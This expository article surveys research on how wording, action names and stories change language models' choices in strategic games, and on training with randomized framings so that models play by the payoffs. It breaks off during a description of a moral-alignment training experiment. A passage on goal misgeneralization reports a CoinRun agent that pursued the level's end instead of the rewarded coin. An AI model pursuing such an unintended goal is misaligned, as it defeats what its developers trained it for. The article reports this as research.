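# Randomizing the names and stories of games in training so that a language model plays by the payoffs

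## When are two differently worded games the same game?

Framing randomization is a way of training a language model to play games of strategy. For each practice game, the trainer randomly draws the names of the actions, the story and the layout of the text, independently of the payoffs. The hope is that the trained model will then choose by the payoffs and not by the words. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem in *Same Game, Different Story*. A user may present the same incentives as a business negotiation, a friendly compromise or a bare table of numbers, and a model may choose differently each time. In their view, a robust model should respond mainly to the incentives and the information in the game. Applying that standard requires a way to tell when two descriptions present the same game. Game theory has an exact answer for the names of actions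 and players, but a much less complete one for stories.

### One table, two stories

A game here consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff table below lists the payoffs for a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example, with player 1's payoff first in each cell. The players choose once, at the same time, and cannot make binding agreements.

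| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's action. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives player 1 more in both cases, so it is a dominant action, and the same holds for player 2. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others'. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every finite game has at least one, as long as players may choose at random between actions. In the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

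Different stories can describe the same table. In one, two firms have agreed to exchange goods, and each can ship full-quality goods or cheap substitutes. If both ship full quality, each earns 3. If only one does, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. If both ship substitutes, each earns 1. In another story, two friends have promised to proofread each other's theses over the weekend, and each can read carefully or skim. If both read carefully, each gets 3. If only one does, that friend gets 0 and the one who skims gets 5. If both skim, each gets 1. Both stories give the same eight numbers in the same cells.

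The Stag Hunt also comes up often in this field. With the payoffs from van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, so the right choice depends on how much each hunter trusts the other to hunt the stag.

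In a pure coordination game, the players get a payoff only if they choose the same action. For example, two people must each pick one of two objects without talking, and each gets 12 dollars if their picks match.

### Translating the names

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define a payoff-equivalent framing by a translation between names. Write *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, *a*₂) for the payoff to player *i* when the players take actions *a*₁ and *a*₂. A new framing gives each action of player *i* a new name through a map ℓᵢ. The map has to be one-to-one: every action gets a name, no two actions of one player share a name, and no name is left over. With *u*′ᵢ for the payoffs in the new wording, the framing is payoff-equivalent if

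*u*′ᵢ(ℓ₁(*a*₁), ℓ₂(*a*₂)) = *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, *a*₂)

for both players and every combination of actions. For the two firms, ℓ turns "cooperate" into "ship full quality" and "defect" into "ship substitutes", and the test comes down to eight equalities, one for each number in the table. Games that pass are isomorphic.

This definition keeps each player in the same role. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider one that also lets players swap roles, provided that their payoffs move with them. Swapping the players may require relabeling their actions too. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so swapping the players alone changes the game. Swapping heads and tails for one player as well restores it.

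A two-by-two game has 2 × 2 = 4 relabelings, because each player's two action names can be assigned in two ways. If the players can also swap seats, there are 8. For *N* players with *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ actions, the count including seat swaps is *N*! × *m*₁! × *m*₂! × … × *m*ₙ!, so two players with three actions each have 72. Swapping seats requires roles that either player could fill. The two proofreading friends can swap, but a buyer and a seller cannot unless someone rewrites the story.

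Some of the eight relabelings produce the same table. Exchanging the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above leaves its table unchanged, so the eight relabelings yield only four different tables. The coordination game with two equally good objects yields only two. A trainer can still produce as many framings of one table as there are pairs of words, because any two distinct names will do for a pair of actions. Recognizing isomorphic games can be hard in general. Tewolde and colleagues show that it is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same shape, a problem with no known polynomial-time method. But the difficulty comes from large numbers of actions, and for a two-by-two game one can simply try all eight relabelings.

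### What should change in the answer, and what should not

Suppose that one prompt uses "A" for cooperating and "B" for defecting, and a second prompt swaps the names. A model that always defects has to answer "B" to the first and "A" to the second. Its output is equivariant, meaning that it changes in step with the renaming, so its policy over the underlying actions is invariant. (A policy is a rule, in this case the model, that gives each action a probability for each prompt.) In symbols, the probability of answering ℓᵢ(*a*) in the new framing must equal the probability of *a* in the old one. If the model defects 70 per cent of the time, it must answer "B" to the first prompt 70 per cent of the time and "A" to the second equally often.

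A model that answers "A" to both prompts cooperates in one and defects in the other, so its choices are inconsistent even though its answers match. A test for invariance therefore needs a parser, a small program that turns the name in the answer back into the underlying action. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues specify one for their benchmark, which scores how little a model's choices shift between framings. They also warn that invariance is different from skill. A model that tosses a fair coin in every game passes the test perfectly while ignoring the payoffs.

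Invariance also forces a model to choose each option half the time in the coordination game with two equally good objects, X and Y. If the names are swapped for both players, the new prompt can be word for word the same as the old one, so the model must answer X with the same probability *p* in both. But X now stands for the other object, so invariance requires *p* = 1 − *p*, which makes *p* one half. Two such models will match in only half of their games. People can do better by settling on whichever option stands out, which game theorists call a focal point.

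Game theorists have mostly accepted this consequence as part of the standard theory. Nash called a permutation of actions that preserves the payoffs a symmetry of the game, and he proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that all its symmetries leave unchanged. A player can therefore always treat interchangeable actions alike in some equilibrium. Renaming the actions also turns each equilibrium of the original game into an equilibrium of the renamed one.

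Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, wanted a theory that picks a single solution for every noncooperative game. As van Damme reports, they required the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, whatever the context in which the game arises. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, give an intuitive argument that the names of actions should not affect the solution. In their example, each player hires an adviser, who writes down the game and picks letters for the actions. The two advisers may assign the letters in different orders, so advice to "play A" would depend only on one adviser's notation.

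I find no comparable argument that covers context as a whole, and van Damme does not treat the wider requirement as settled.

In one of van Damme's examples, two players want to meet but prefer different places. One place is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and the other has these payoffs reversed. If player 1 enters this game after turning down a safe alternative, player 2 may infer that player 1 will go to the place worth 3 to player 1. Harsanyi and Selten's requirement rules out that inference, because the payoff table is the same with or without the earlier choice. Van Damme considers both positions coherent and leaves the choice to the reader.

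### Changes that go further than renaming

Multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 100 and adding 20 raises mutual cooperation to 320 each and mutual defection to 120 each, but defecting is still dominant. Van Damme notes that any positive linear transformation of this kind leaves best responses, and therefore equilibria, unchanged. The size of the payoffs can still matter if they are sums of money. In a Stag Hunt, a cautious player may sensibly hunt hares when thousands of dollars are at stake and gamble on the stag for small change. Rescaling is therefore a separate test from renaming, since a model that reacts to it may be responding to the amounts rather than the wording.

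Looser definitions of sameness ignore more of the differences between games. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) reserves the word "isomorphic" for games that differ only in their labels, and credits Harsanyi and Selten with two weaker versions, one of which keeps only each player's ranking of the outcomes. Under that version, the two-by-two games fall into 144 classes. But rankings alone are not enough to decide how to play. In the Stag Hunt above, going for the stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so with a probability above 2/3. Raising the payoff for a shared stag from 4 to 40 leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers that threshold to about 5 per cent.

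Two games can have identical best responses and still be different games. Suppose we change the original Stag Hunt by subtracting 3 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunter goes for the stag. A shared stag is now worth 1 to each hunter, shared hares are still worth 2 each, and a mismatch gives both hunters nothing. Neither hunter's best response changes, because the subtraction depends only on what the other hunter does. But both hunters now do better by hunting hares together than by sharing a stag, which is the reverse of the original game.

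Wording can also add or remove a fact, which changes the problem the reader faces. If the two firms learn that they will trade again every month, they are no longer in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, and a firm may ship good merchandise today to protect next month's deal. If the prompt omits the other player's payoffs, the reader can't work out what that player has reason to do.

The word "friends" is harder to classify. Suppose each friend values the other's payoff at three quarters of her own. If her friend reads carefully, reading carefully is worth 5.25 to her and skimming is worth 5. If her friend skims, the values are 3.75 and 1.75, so cooperating is now dominant. But if the numbers in the prompt already include everything the players care about, the friendship doesn't change the payoffs, and defecting remains dominant whatever a player believes about the other. In the Stag Hunt, the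 word could matter even with the payoffs fixed, because it may raise a hunter's confidence in her partner above the 2/3 she needs. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own measurements. A model might cooperate because it predicts a cooperative partner, because it follows a social norm, or because of associations it learned from stories, and a cooperation rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

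### How reward changes a language model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and sampling one. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities using rewards. The model reads a prompt that contains a game and writes an answer, from which the parser extracts an action. A fixed program or another model supplies the other player's action, and the payoff table gives the reward. The training program then raises the probability of answers that earned more and lowers the probability of those that earned less.

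A reward of 3 is good in one game and poor in another, so each reward needs a baseline for comparison. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the baseline is the average reward of those answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards are spread).

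Suppose the model answers one Prisoner's Dilemma prompt eight times against a player who cooperates. Six answers cooperate and earn 3 each, and two defect and earn 5 each. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each cooperating answer gets an advantage of about −0.58 and each defecting one about +1.73. The update makes defection more likely on that prompt. Clipping limits the size of each step so that one lucky batch doesn't change the model too much.

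Multiplying all the rewards by 100, or adding 20 to each, leaves the advantages unchanged, so the size of the stakes can affect the model only through the text of the prompt. If all eight answers choose the same action against the same opponent, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that trainers often run GRPO with many more answers per prompt than they use with related methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers to that prompt.

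The training program usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training began. The penalty is a number β, chosen in advance, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference model's. The divergence is the average, over all possible answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, weighted by the new probabilities. If a model cooperated 90 per cent of the time before training and now cooperates half the time, the divergence is about 0.51. If it now cooperates only 10 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 1.76. At β = 0 the model can drift without penalty, and the larger β is, the more extra reward is needed to outweigh a given departure from the reference model.

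## How much does wording change the play of current language models?

Training on reworded games is worthwhile only if wording meaningfully changes a model's choices. The size of the effect depends on the model and on what the experimenter rewrites. In experiments so far, renaming the actions makes little difference to the stronger models. Changing the story or rewriting the role can make a large difference, and in one case cooperation fell from 98 per cent to 23 per cent. The newest models tested include GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, and their successors may behave differently.

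### Chief executives and friends

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four games in five social settings. The first part of the prompt cast the model as a head of state at a summit, a chief executive meeting another, an industry leader discussing environmental commitments, an employee competing with a teammate for a promotion, or someone trying to reach a compromise with a friend. The second part gave the payoffs. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and setting 300 times, for 18,000 decisions in all.

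The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (also called Chicken), and the Prisoner's Delight. In Snowdrift, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so each wants to do the opposite of the other. In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is the dominant action, so there is no dilemma.

Lorè and Heydari published their cooperation rates as charts. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later reconstructed the figures below from those charts for the business and friend settings. Each cell gives the percentage of runs in which the model cooperated as a chief executive, followed by the percentage in which it cooperated as a friend.

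| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8.7 → 32.3 | 0 → 98.7 | 3.3 → 91.3 |
| Snowdrift | 13.0 → 34.0 | 0 → 99.0 | 14.0 → 93.0 |
| Stag Hunt | 16.7 → 33.7 | 81.7 → 99.7 | 56.7 → 100 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19.0 → 43.3 | 100 → 100 | 86.0 → 100 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated as a chief executive and almost always did as a friend. People also tend to cooperate more when the same game has a community-minded name than when it has a market one. But according to Lorè and Heydari, GPT-4's explanations in the friend setting stressed the long-term relationship over immediate payoffs, although the prompt described the game otherwise. This suggests that GPT-4 was adding a fact that wasn't in the prompt, rather than simply being generous.

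Most of the effect on GPT-4 came from the friend setting. Lorè and Heydari fitted a regression that predicts cooperation from the game and the setting, then measured how much worse the prediction became when they left out each game or setting. For GPT-4, the friend setting scored 0.161 on this measure, and none of the other four settings scored above 0.032. The four games scored between 0.142 and 0.186. A test without the friend setting would have found GPT-4 fairly steady across settings. For GPT-3.5, all five settings mattered more than any of the games.

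### A score for robustness, and its blind spot

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues condense such comparisons into one number. For each framing *f* of a game, let π(*f*) be the share of runs in which the model chose each action. The robustness score is

*R* = 1 − max *D*(π(*f*), π(*f*′)) / log 2,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of framings and *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute *D*, take the midpoint of the two distributions, work out the KL divergence of each from that midpoint, and average the two results. Log 2 is the largest value that *D* can reach, so *R* is 1 if the model plays identically in every framing and 0 if it always cooperates in one and always defects in another.

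In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 0 per cent of the business runs and 98.7 per cent of the friend runs, so the midpoint is 49.3 per cent cooperation and 50.7 per cent defection. With base-2 logarithms, dividing by log 2 changes nothing, because log₂ 2 is 1. The business distribution diverges from the midpoint by log₂(1/0.507), or 0.981. The friend distribution diverges from it by 0.987 × log₂(0.987/0.493) + 0.013 × log₂(0.013/0.507), or about 0.917. The average of the two divergences is 0.949, so *R* is about 0.05.

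The same calculation gives GPT-3.5 a score of 0.93, even though its cooperation rate nearly quadrupled between the two stories. The divergence grows slowly at first, so a high score can hide a shift that would matter in practice. It is best to report the raw difference in cooperation alongside the score. The score uses the worst pair of framings, so adding framings can lower it but never raise it, and two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same framings.

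A more serious weakness is that a model can score well while playing badly. A model that tosses a coin in every game gets a perfect 1. In the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is dominant, GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19 per cent of the business runs and 43 per cent of the friend runs. It still scored 0.95, because it made much the same mistake in both stories.

So a test also has to measure how much the model responds to payoffs, which the table above allows us to check roughly. A player who cares only about the stated payoffs should go from 0 per cent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 100 per cent in the Prisoner's Delight. GPT-4 did that in the business story. In the friend story it moved by about one point, because it already cooperated nearly all the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. LLaMa-2 moved by 83 points in the business story and 9 in the friend story, while GPT-3.5 moved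 by 10 or 11 points in both. GPT-4 could evidently read the payoffs, but the friend story kept it from acting on them.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a more formal measure, although they report no estimates of it. They assume that the log-odds of cooperating equal a number λ times the expected gain from cooperating, after rescaling the game so that its payoffs span a range of 1. A player with a λ of zero chooses at random, and one with a large λ almost always takes the better action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating earns on average 1.5 points less than defecting, or 0.3 less after rescaling. A model that cooperates 10 per cent of the time would have a λ of about 7.3. But their formula sets negative values of λ to zero, so a model that nearly always cooperates in this game gets the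 same λ as one that chooses at random. The estimate also depends on a guess about what the model expects the other player to do.

### Adding numbers and removing the story

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 newer models on 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. They used GPT-5.1 to match each risk to one or more of six two-by-two games, write a scenario with payoffs between −10 and 10, and screen the results for realism and correct structure. The screening removed about 15 per cent. Two people sorted 30 of the remaining scenarios into the six games from the text alone, and agreed with each other on 26.

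In the standard version, the model sees only prose, without numbers. In one scenario, a defense minister decides whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The text describes all four outcomes and makes clear which are best and worst for the minister. Each model plays both sides, and Cobben and colleagues record how often its choices form a Nash equilibrium and how often they maximize the players' total payoff.

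The models differed widely even with the original wording. On the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.98 for maximizing the total payoff and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.02. The average across all 15 models was 0.47.

When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the prose, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points and welfare-maximizing play fell by 10.6 points, averaged over the 14 models they tested in both versions. The effect varied by model. Welfare-maximizing play fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

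A further test used 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas that gave only the payoffs, with no story. Equilibrium play averaged 0.912, with a spread of 0.218. The models had maximized total welfare in nearly half of the prose versions, so most of them must have defected far more often without the story.

Both of these changes alter the information the model receives, so neither is just a relabeling. Adding numbers gives the model the exact size of each payoff, while the prose only ranked them. This should make no difference to a payoff-maximizing player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken, as in the Stag Hunt, the sizes affect how much risk is worth taking. Removing the story takes away much more. The prose about autonomous weapons mentions accidental escalation and drones that kill without human confirmation, and a model may reasonably care about people who are not players in the game. The high rate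 of defection on bare tables therefore combines two effects. Some models treat a payoff table as a cue to play selfishly, and some had been responding to harms that the table leaves out. Only the benchmark's third manipulation, shuffling the order of the options, keeps the information the same, and the models did 10.5 points worse in coordination games because of it.

Cobben and colleagues favor the first explanation and suggest that visible payoffs bring out more self-interested reasoning. They have some indirect evidence. In 12,255 pieces of written reasoning from four models, the frequency of payoff maximization was 0.27 lower where the outcome was socially optimal than where it was not. But this compares outcomes rather than versions of the prompt, so it doesn't show what effect the numbers had. A better test would keep every consequence in the text and vary only whether the payoffs appear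 as words or as figures.

### Changing only the names

A cleaner test changes only the action names. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) did this with two repeated games in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with "stag" and "hare" from the Stag Hunt but kept the payoffs, so that the names suggested the wrong game. In a 24-round game of Rock-Paper-Scissors, they reversed the rules, so that scissors beat rock and rock beat paper. Swapping the words "rock" and "paper" turns the reversed game into the original, so the two differ only in their action names.

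This had little apparent effect on the stronger models. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for instance, the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models played about as steadily as before. Mistral Large did worse in both games, playing more erratically and taking longer to respond to its opponent's pattern. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that such models rely partly on familiar templates and not only on the payoffs. They ran most games only five times per condition, so they could have missed small effects in the stronger models.

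Models had more trouble with changed payoffs than with changed names. In another version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a round of rock against paper counted three times as much as any other. The equilibrium strategy is then to play scissors three fifths of the time and rock and paper one fifth each. Many models still played each option about a third of the time, so an opponent who always played paper would win an average of two thirds of a point per round against them. Their main fault was that they responded too little to the payoffs, which training on new names alone would not obviously fix.

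A single letter can affect how a language model plays, at least in mid-sized models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, open-weight models whose activations outsiders can inspect. The models played two-by-two games with randomly drawn payoffs against an opponent who chose between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. Sobotka and colleagues trained a probe, a linear formula that extracts an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the model's activations. They worked out the best response to that estimate and checked whether the model chose it.

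The model often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was called A. When it was called B, the probability was much lower and varied widely from game to game. The preference stayed with the letter A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first, so it was not a preference for whichever option came first. Writing the estimate of the opponent's strategy into the prompt weakened the bias but did not remove it.

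They also retold the matrix games as financial decisions by a chief executive, with prompts modeled on those of Lorè and Heydari. This time the results barely changed, except that the probes recovered the opponent's strategy substantially less accurately in the smaller models. But this test covered only what the models had worked out about the opponent and how they revised it, not the actions they chose, so it is compatible with the large effects that stories have on choices elsewhere. Wording may mainly affect how the model settles on an action after it has understood the situation. The letter bias fits that idea, and so does their finding that best responses to the probes' estimates would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95 per cent of games.

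Newer models may be less prone to this. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly disappears in games with two actions but returns in games with three.

Some researchers now choose labels with such preferences in mind. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) recoded the options of Rock-Paper-Scissors in case models favored particular numbers or the conventional names. Recoding can protect an experiment against a known bias, but it only replaces one set of names with another. Measuring how much names matter requires comparing results across several sets.

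### Moral wording and role descriptions

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They worded the game in a standard way, in moral terms or in terms of risk. Separately, they wrote the player's persona, the character and strategy the model is to adopt, in a plain, descriptive or tabular format. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, with 30 runs per condition.

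| | Wording of the game | Format of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 (not significant) | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

Moral and risk wording had a modest effect on most of these models. The smaller figures may partly reflect chance, because the largest of three differences will be above zero even if wording had no effect. Persona format had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the plain persona and 23.0 per cent with the descriptive one.

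Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted least to the wording of the game and most to the format of the persona, so a test of the game's wording alone would have made it look robust. Stability under one kind of rewording is evidently poor evidence of stability under another. This also matters for training, because a trainer has to decide what to randomize.

The persona results are harder to interpret than those of a simple renaming. Ye and colleagues treat the formats as versions of the same persona, but a fuller description can easily suggest attitudes that a plain one doesn't. The games are also repeated, so if one copy defects early, the other may retaliate, and a small initial difference can grow over ten rounds. Switching from the plain to the descriptive format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75 points against its own copy.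 DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, reacted less when it faced its copy. A gap from a repeated game is therefore not a good estimate of how much the wording affects a single choice.

### Errors in the measurement

Errors sometimes come from the software that processes the answers. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked the first release of their study against the raw transcripts of 1,855 games and published a long list of corrections.

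Pechon-Elkins and Chun presented a bluffing game in different framings to Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to hold that number or a higher one, and the opponent may challenge the claim. An error in the analysis code initially reversed the result. After the correction, Claude Haiku bluffed at a rate of about 0.59 in every framing, while GPT-4o-mini's rate varied with the framing, from 0.08 to between 0.65 and 0.67.

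Another error affected all of their games. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), and some models reached the limit before making a decision. The parser then replaced the empty answer with a fixed action, without flagging the substitution. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7 per cent of the recorded moves came from the parser rather than a model. The published profile of one model, Kimi K2, was worthless for the same reason.

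A fault like this can make a model look either less or more sensitive to framing than it is. If the parser records "cooperate" for every empty answer, a model that runs out of space in 80 per cent of its answers will look stable in every framing, whatever it would have chosen. If the friend story leads to longer reasoning than the business story, more of its answers will be cut off, and the same parser will record extra cooperation among friends that the model did not choose. The remedy is to count unreadable answers separately for each framing. Georgousis and colleagues did report their failures, which stayed below 1 per cent for every model. Cobben and colleagues score an unreadable answer as incorrect, which at least avoids recording a choice the model did not make.

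Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had to qualify their estimates of λ, which measures payoff sensitivity. For the bluffing game, they had computed it from a payoff formula that didn't match the rules the models played by. Even with the right formula, λ depends on the scale of the payoffs and on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. For a game with a dominant action, a simpler check with no fitted parameter is to change the payoffs so that the other action becomes dominant, keep the wording fixed, and count how often the model switches.

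## Why does reward alone leave sensitivity to wording in place?

Rewarding a model with a game's payoffs does not ensure that it plays by them, because the reward depends only on which action the model takes. A model can find the right action by comparing the payoffs, by preferring a certain name, or by picking whichever option the prompt lists last. If these rules agree on every training prompt, they all earn the same reward, even if they lead to different actions on other prompts.

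### Different rules with the same reward

Suppose a trainer uses a single prompt, the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt lists cooperating first, as "A", and defecting second, as "B". If the other player cooperates half the time, defecting earns 3 points on average and cooperating earns 1.5. The table shows the move that each of three rules produces on this prompt and on two prompts not used in training.

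| Rule | Training prompt | Names swapped, order kept | Same names, Prisoner's Delight payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the dominant action | defects | defects | cooperates |
| Choose "B" | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Choose the second option | defects | defects | defects |

All three rules earn 3 points per game in training, but only the rule that looks for the dominant action is right on both of the other prompts. Further training on the first prompt cannot separate them, because training maximizes the average reward

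*J*(π) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) *R*(*x*, *a*).

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that prompt *x* comes up in training, π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the policy then takes action *a*, and *R*(*x*, *a*) is the expected payoff. If a prompt never comes up, its *P*(*x*) is zero, so the policy's actions on it don't affect *J*.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training procedure that can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In its examples, from medical imaging to language processing, such models behaved very differently from one another in deployment. Testing a language model on new games will therefore miss the problem if the better action still has the name it had in training.

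In a well-known example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the reward was exactly what they intended. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent could still get past obstacles, but it was pursuing the wrong goal.

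Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze in which the agent had to find a piece of cheese, and varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. So a little variation sometimes helps a lot, but a trainer can't count on it.

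Language models can similarly come to depend on the wording of their training prompts. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained small models to act in two text worlds, one involving navigation among objects and the other household tasks. They described each situation in four ways with the same information: two lists in different orders, a version with tags, and a natural-language paraphrase. After training on one of the lists, two models completed more than 90 per cent of the household tasks in that wording. Their success rate fell by over 30 per cent when they were given the paraphrase instead.

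Training on all four wordings made the results more even, though no model reached the best scores from training on a single wording. The models' internal representations still grouped prompts by wording. In the household tasks, two different situations in the same wording had a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, while the same situation in two wordings had a similarity of only 0.37 to 0.50. A model can evidently succeed in several wordings without representing them as the same situation, which is a reason to be cautious about how it will handle a wording it was not trained on.

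### How a label can outweigh the payoffs

A small example shows why a model might learn the label and not the payoffs. Suppose a model has two cues for which action is better. The payoff cue has size 1 and the label cue has size 2, because a single word is easier to pick up than a comparison of four numbers. The log-odds of choosing the better action are

*z* = 1 × *w*ₚ + 2 × *w*ₗ,

where *w*ₚ is the weight on the payoff cue and *w*ₗ is the weight on the label cue. The probability of the better action is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Both weights start at zero, so the model begins by tossing a coin.

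When the better action pays one point more than the other, the expected reward rises one for one with *p*, the probability of choosing the better action. If that action also has the same name in every training prompt, the slope of the expected reward is *p*(1 − *p*) with respect to the payoff weight and 2*p*(1 − *p*) with respect to the label weight. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to these slopes, so it adds twice as much to the label weight as to the payoff weight.

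When the log-odds reach 5, the payoff weight is 1 and the label weight is 2. The payoff cue contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the log-odds and the label cue contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The model picks the better action 99.3 per cent of the time. If we swap the names, the label cue's contribution becomes negative and the log-odds fall to 1 − 4 = −3, so the model picks the better action only 4.7 per cent of the time.

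More training on the same framing makes this worse, even though the training reward goes up. With weights of 2 and 4, the model would be right 99.995 per cent of the time in training and about 0.2 per cent of the time after a swap.

If the label instead points to the better action in half of the prompts and to the worse action in the other half, its effects cancel. While the label weight is zero, *p* is the same in both halves, so the label's slope is 2*p*(1 − *p*) in one half and −2*p*(1 − *p*) in the other, and only the payoff weight grows on average. An uneven batch can still shift the label weight, but these shifts have no consistent direction. Learning is slower, however, because the payoff weight has to reach 5 on its own, which takes five times as many steps of the same size.

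A real language model already has preferences before this training starts, and randomization can reduce those too. If we start randomizing the labels for the model with weights of 1 and 2, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.045 where the label misleads and only about 0.007 where it helps. The misleading prompts therefore have the larger effect, and on average the label weight shrinks while the payoff weight grows.

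The example assumes that we know the size of each cue, which we rarely do for a large network. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, although nothing in the reward favored color over shape.

### An experiment with fixed labels

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) came close to testing what a language model learns when the action names never change in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They wanted to teach moral behavior through rewards, but several of their checks are directly relevant to wording. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt used "action1" for cooperating and "action2" for defecting, gave the payoffs in a table and reported both players' last moves. They varied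 the order in which the text mentioned the two actions but kept the names and the table the same.

The experiments compared several rewards. A "game" reward equaled the points the model itself scored. A "deontological" reward deducted 3 points for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and a "utilitarian" reward added up both players' points. Some runs combined the game reward with the deontological penalty, and others switched from the game reward to a moral one halfway through. The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted names.

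Training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO extends, and ran for 1,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. The opponent was either a second model that was also being trained or a fixed program that copied the model's previous move.

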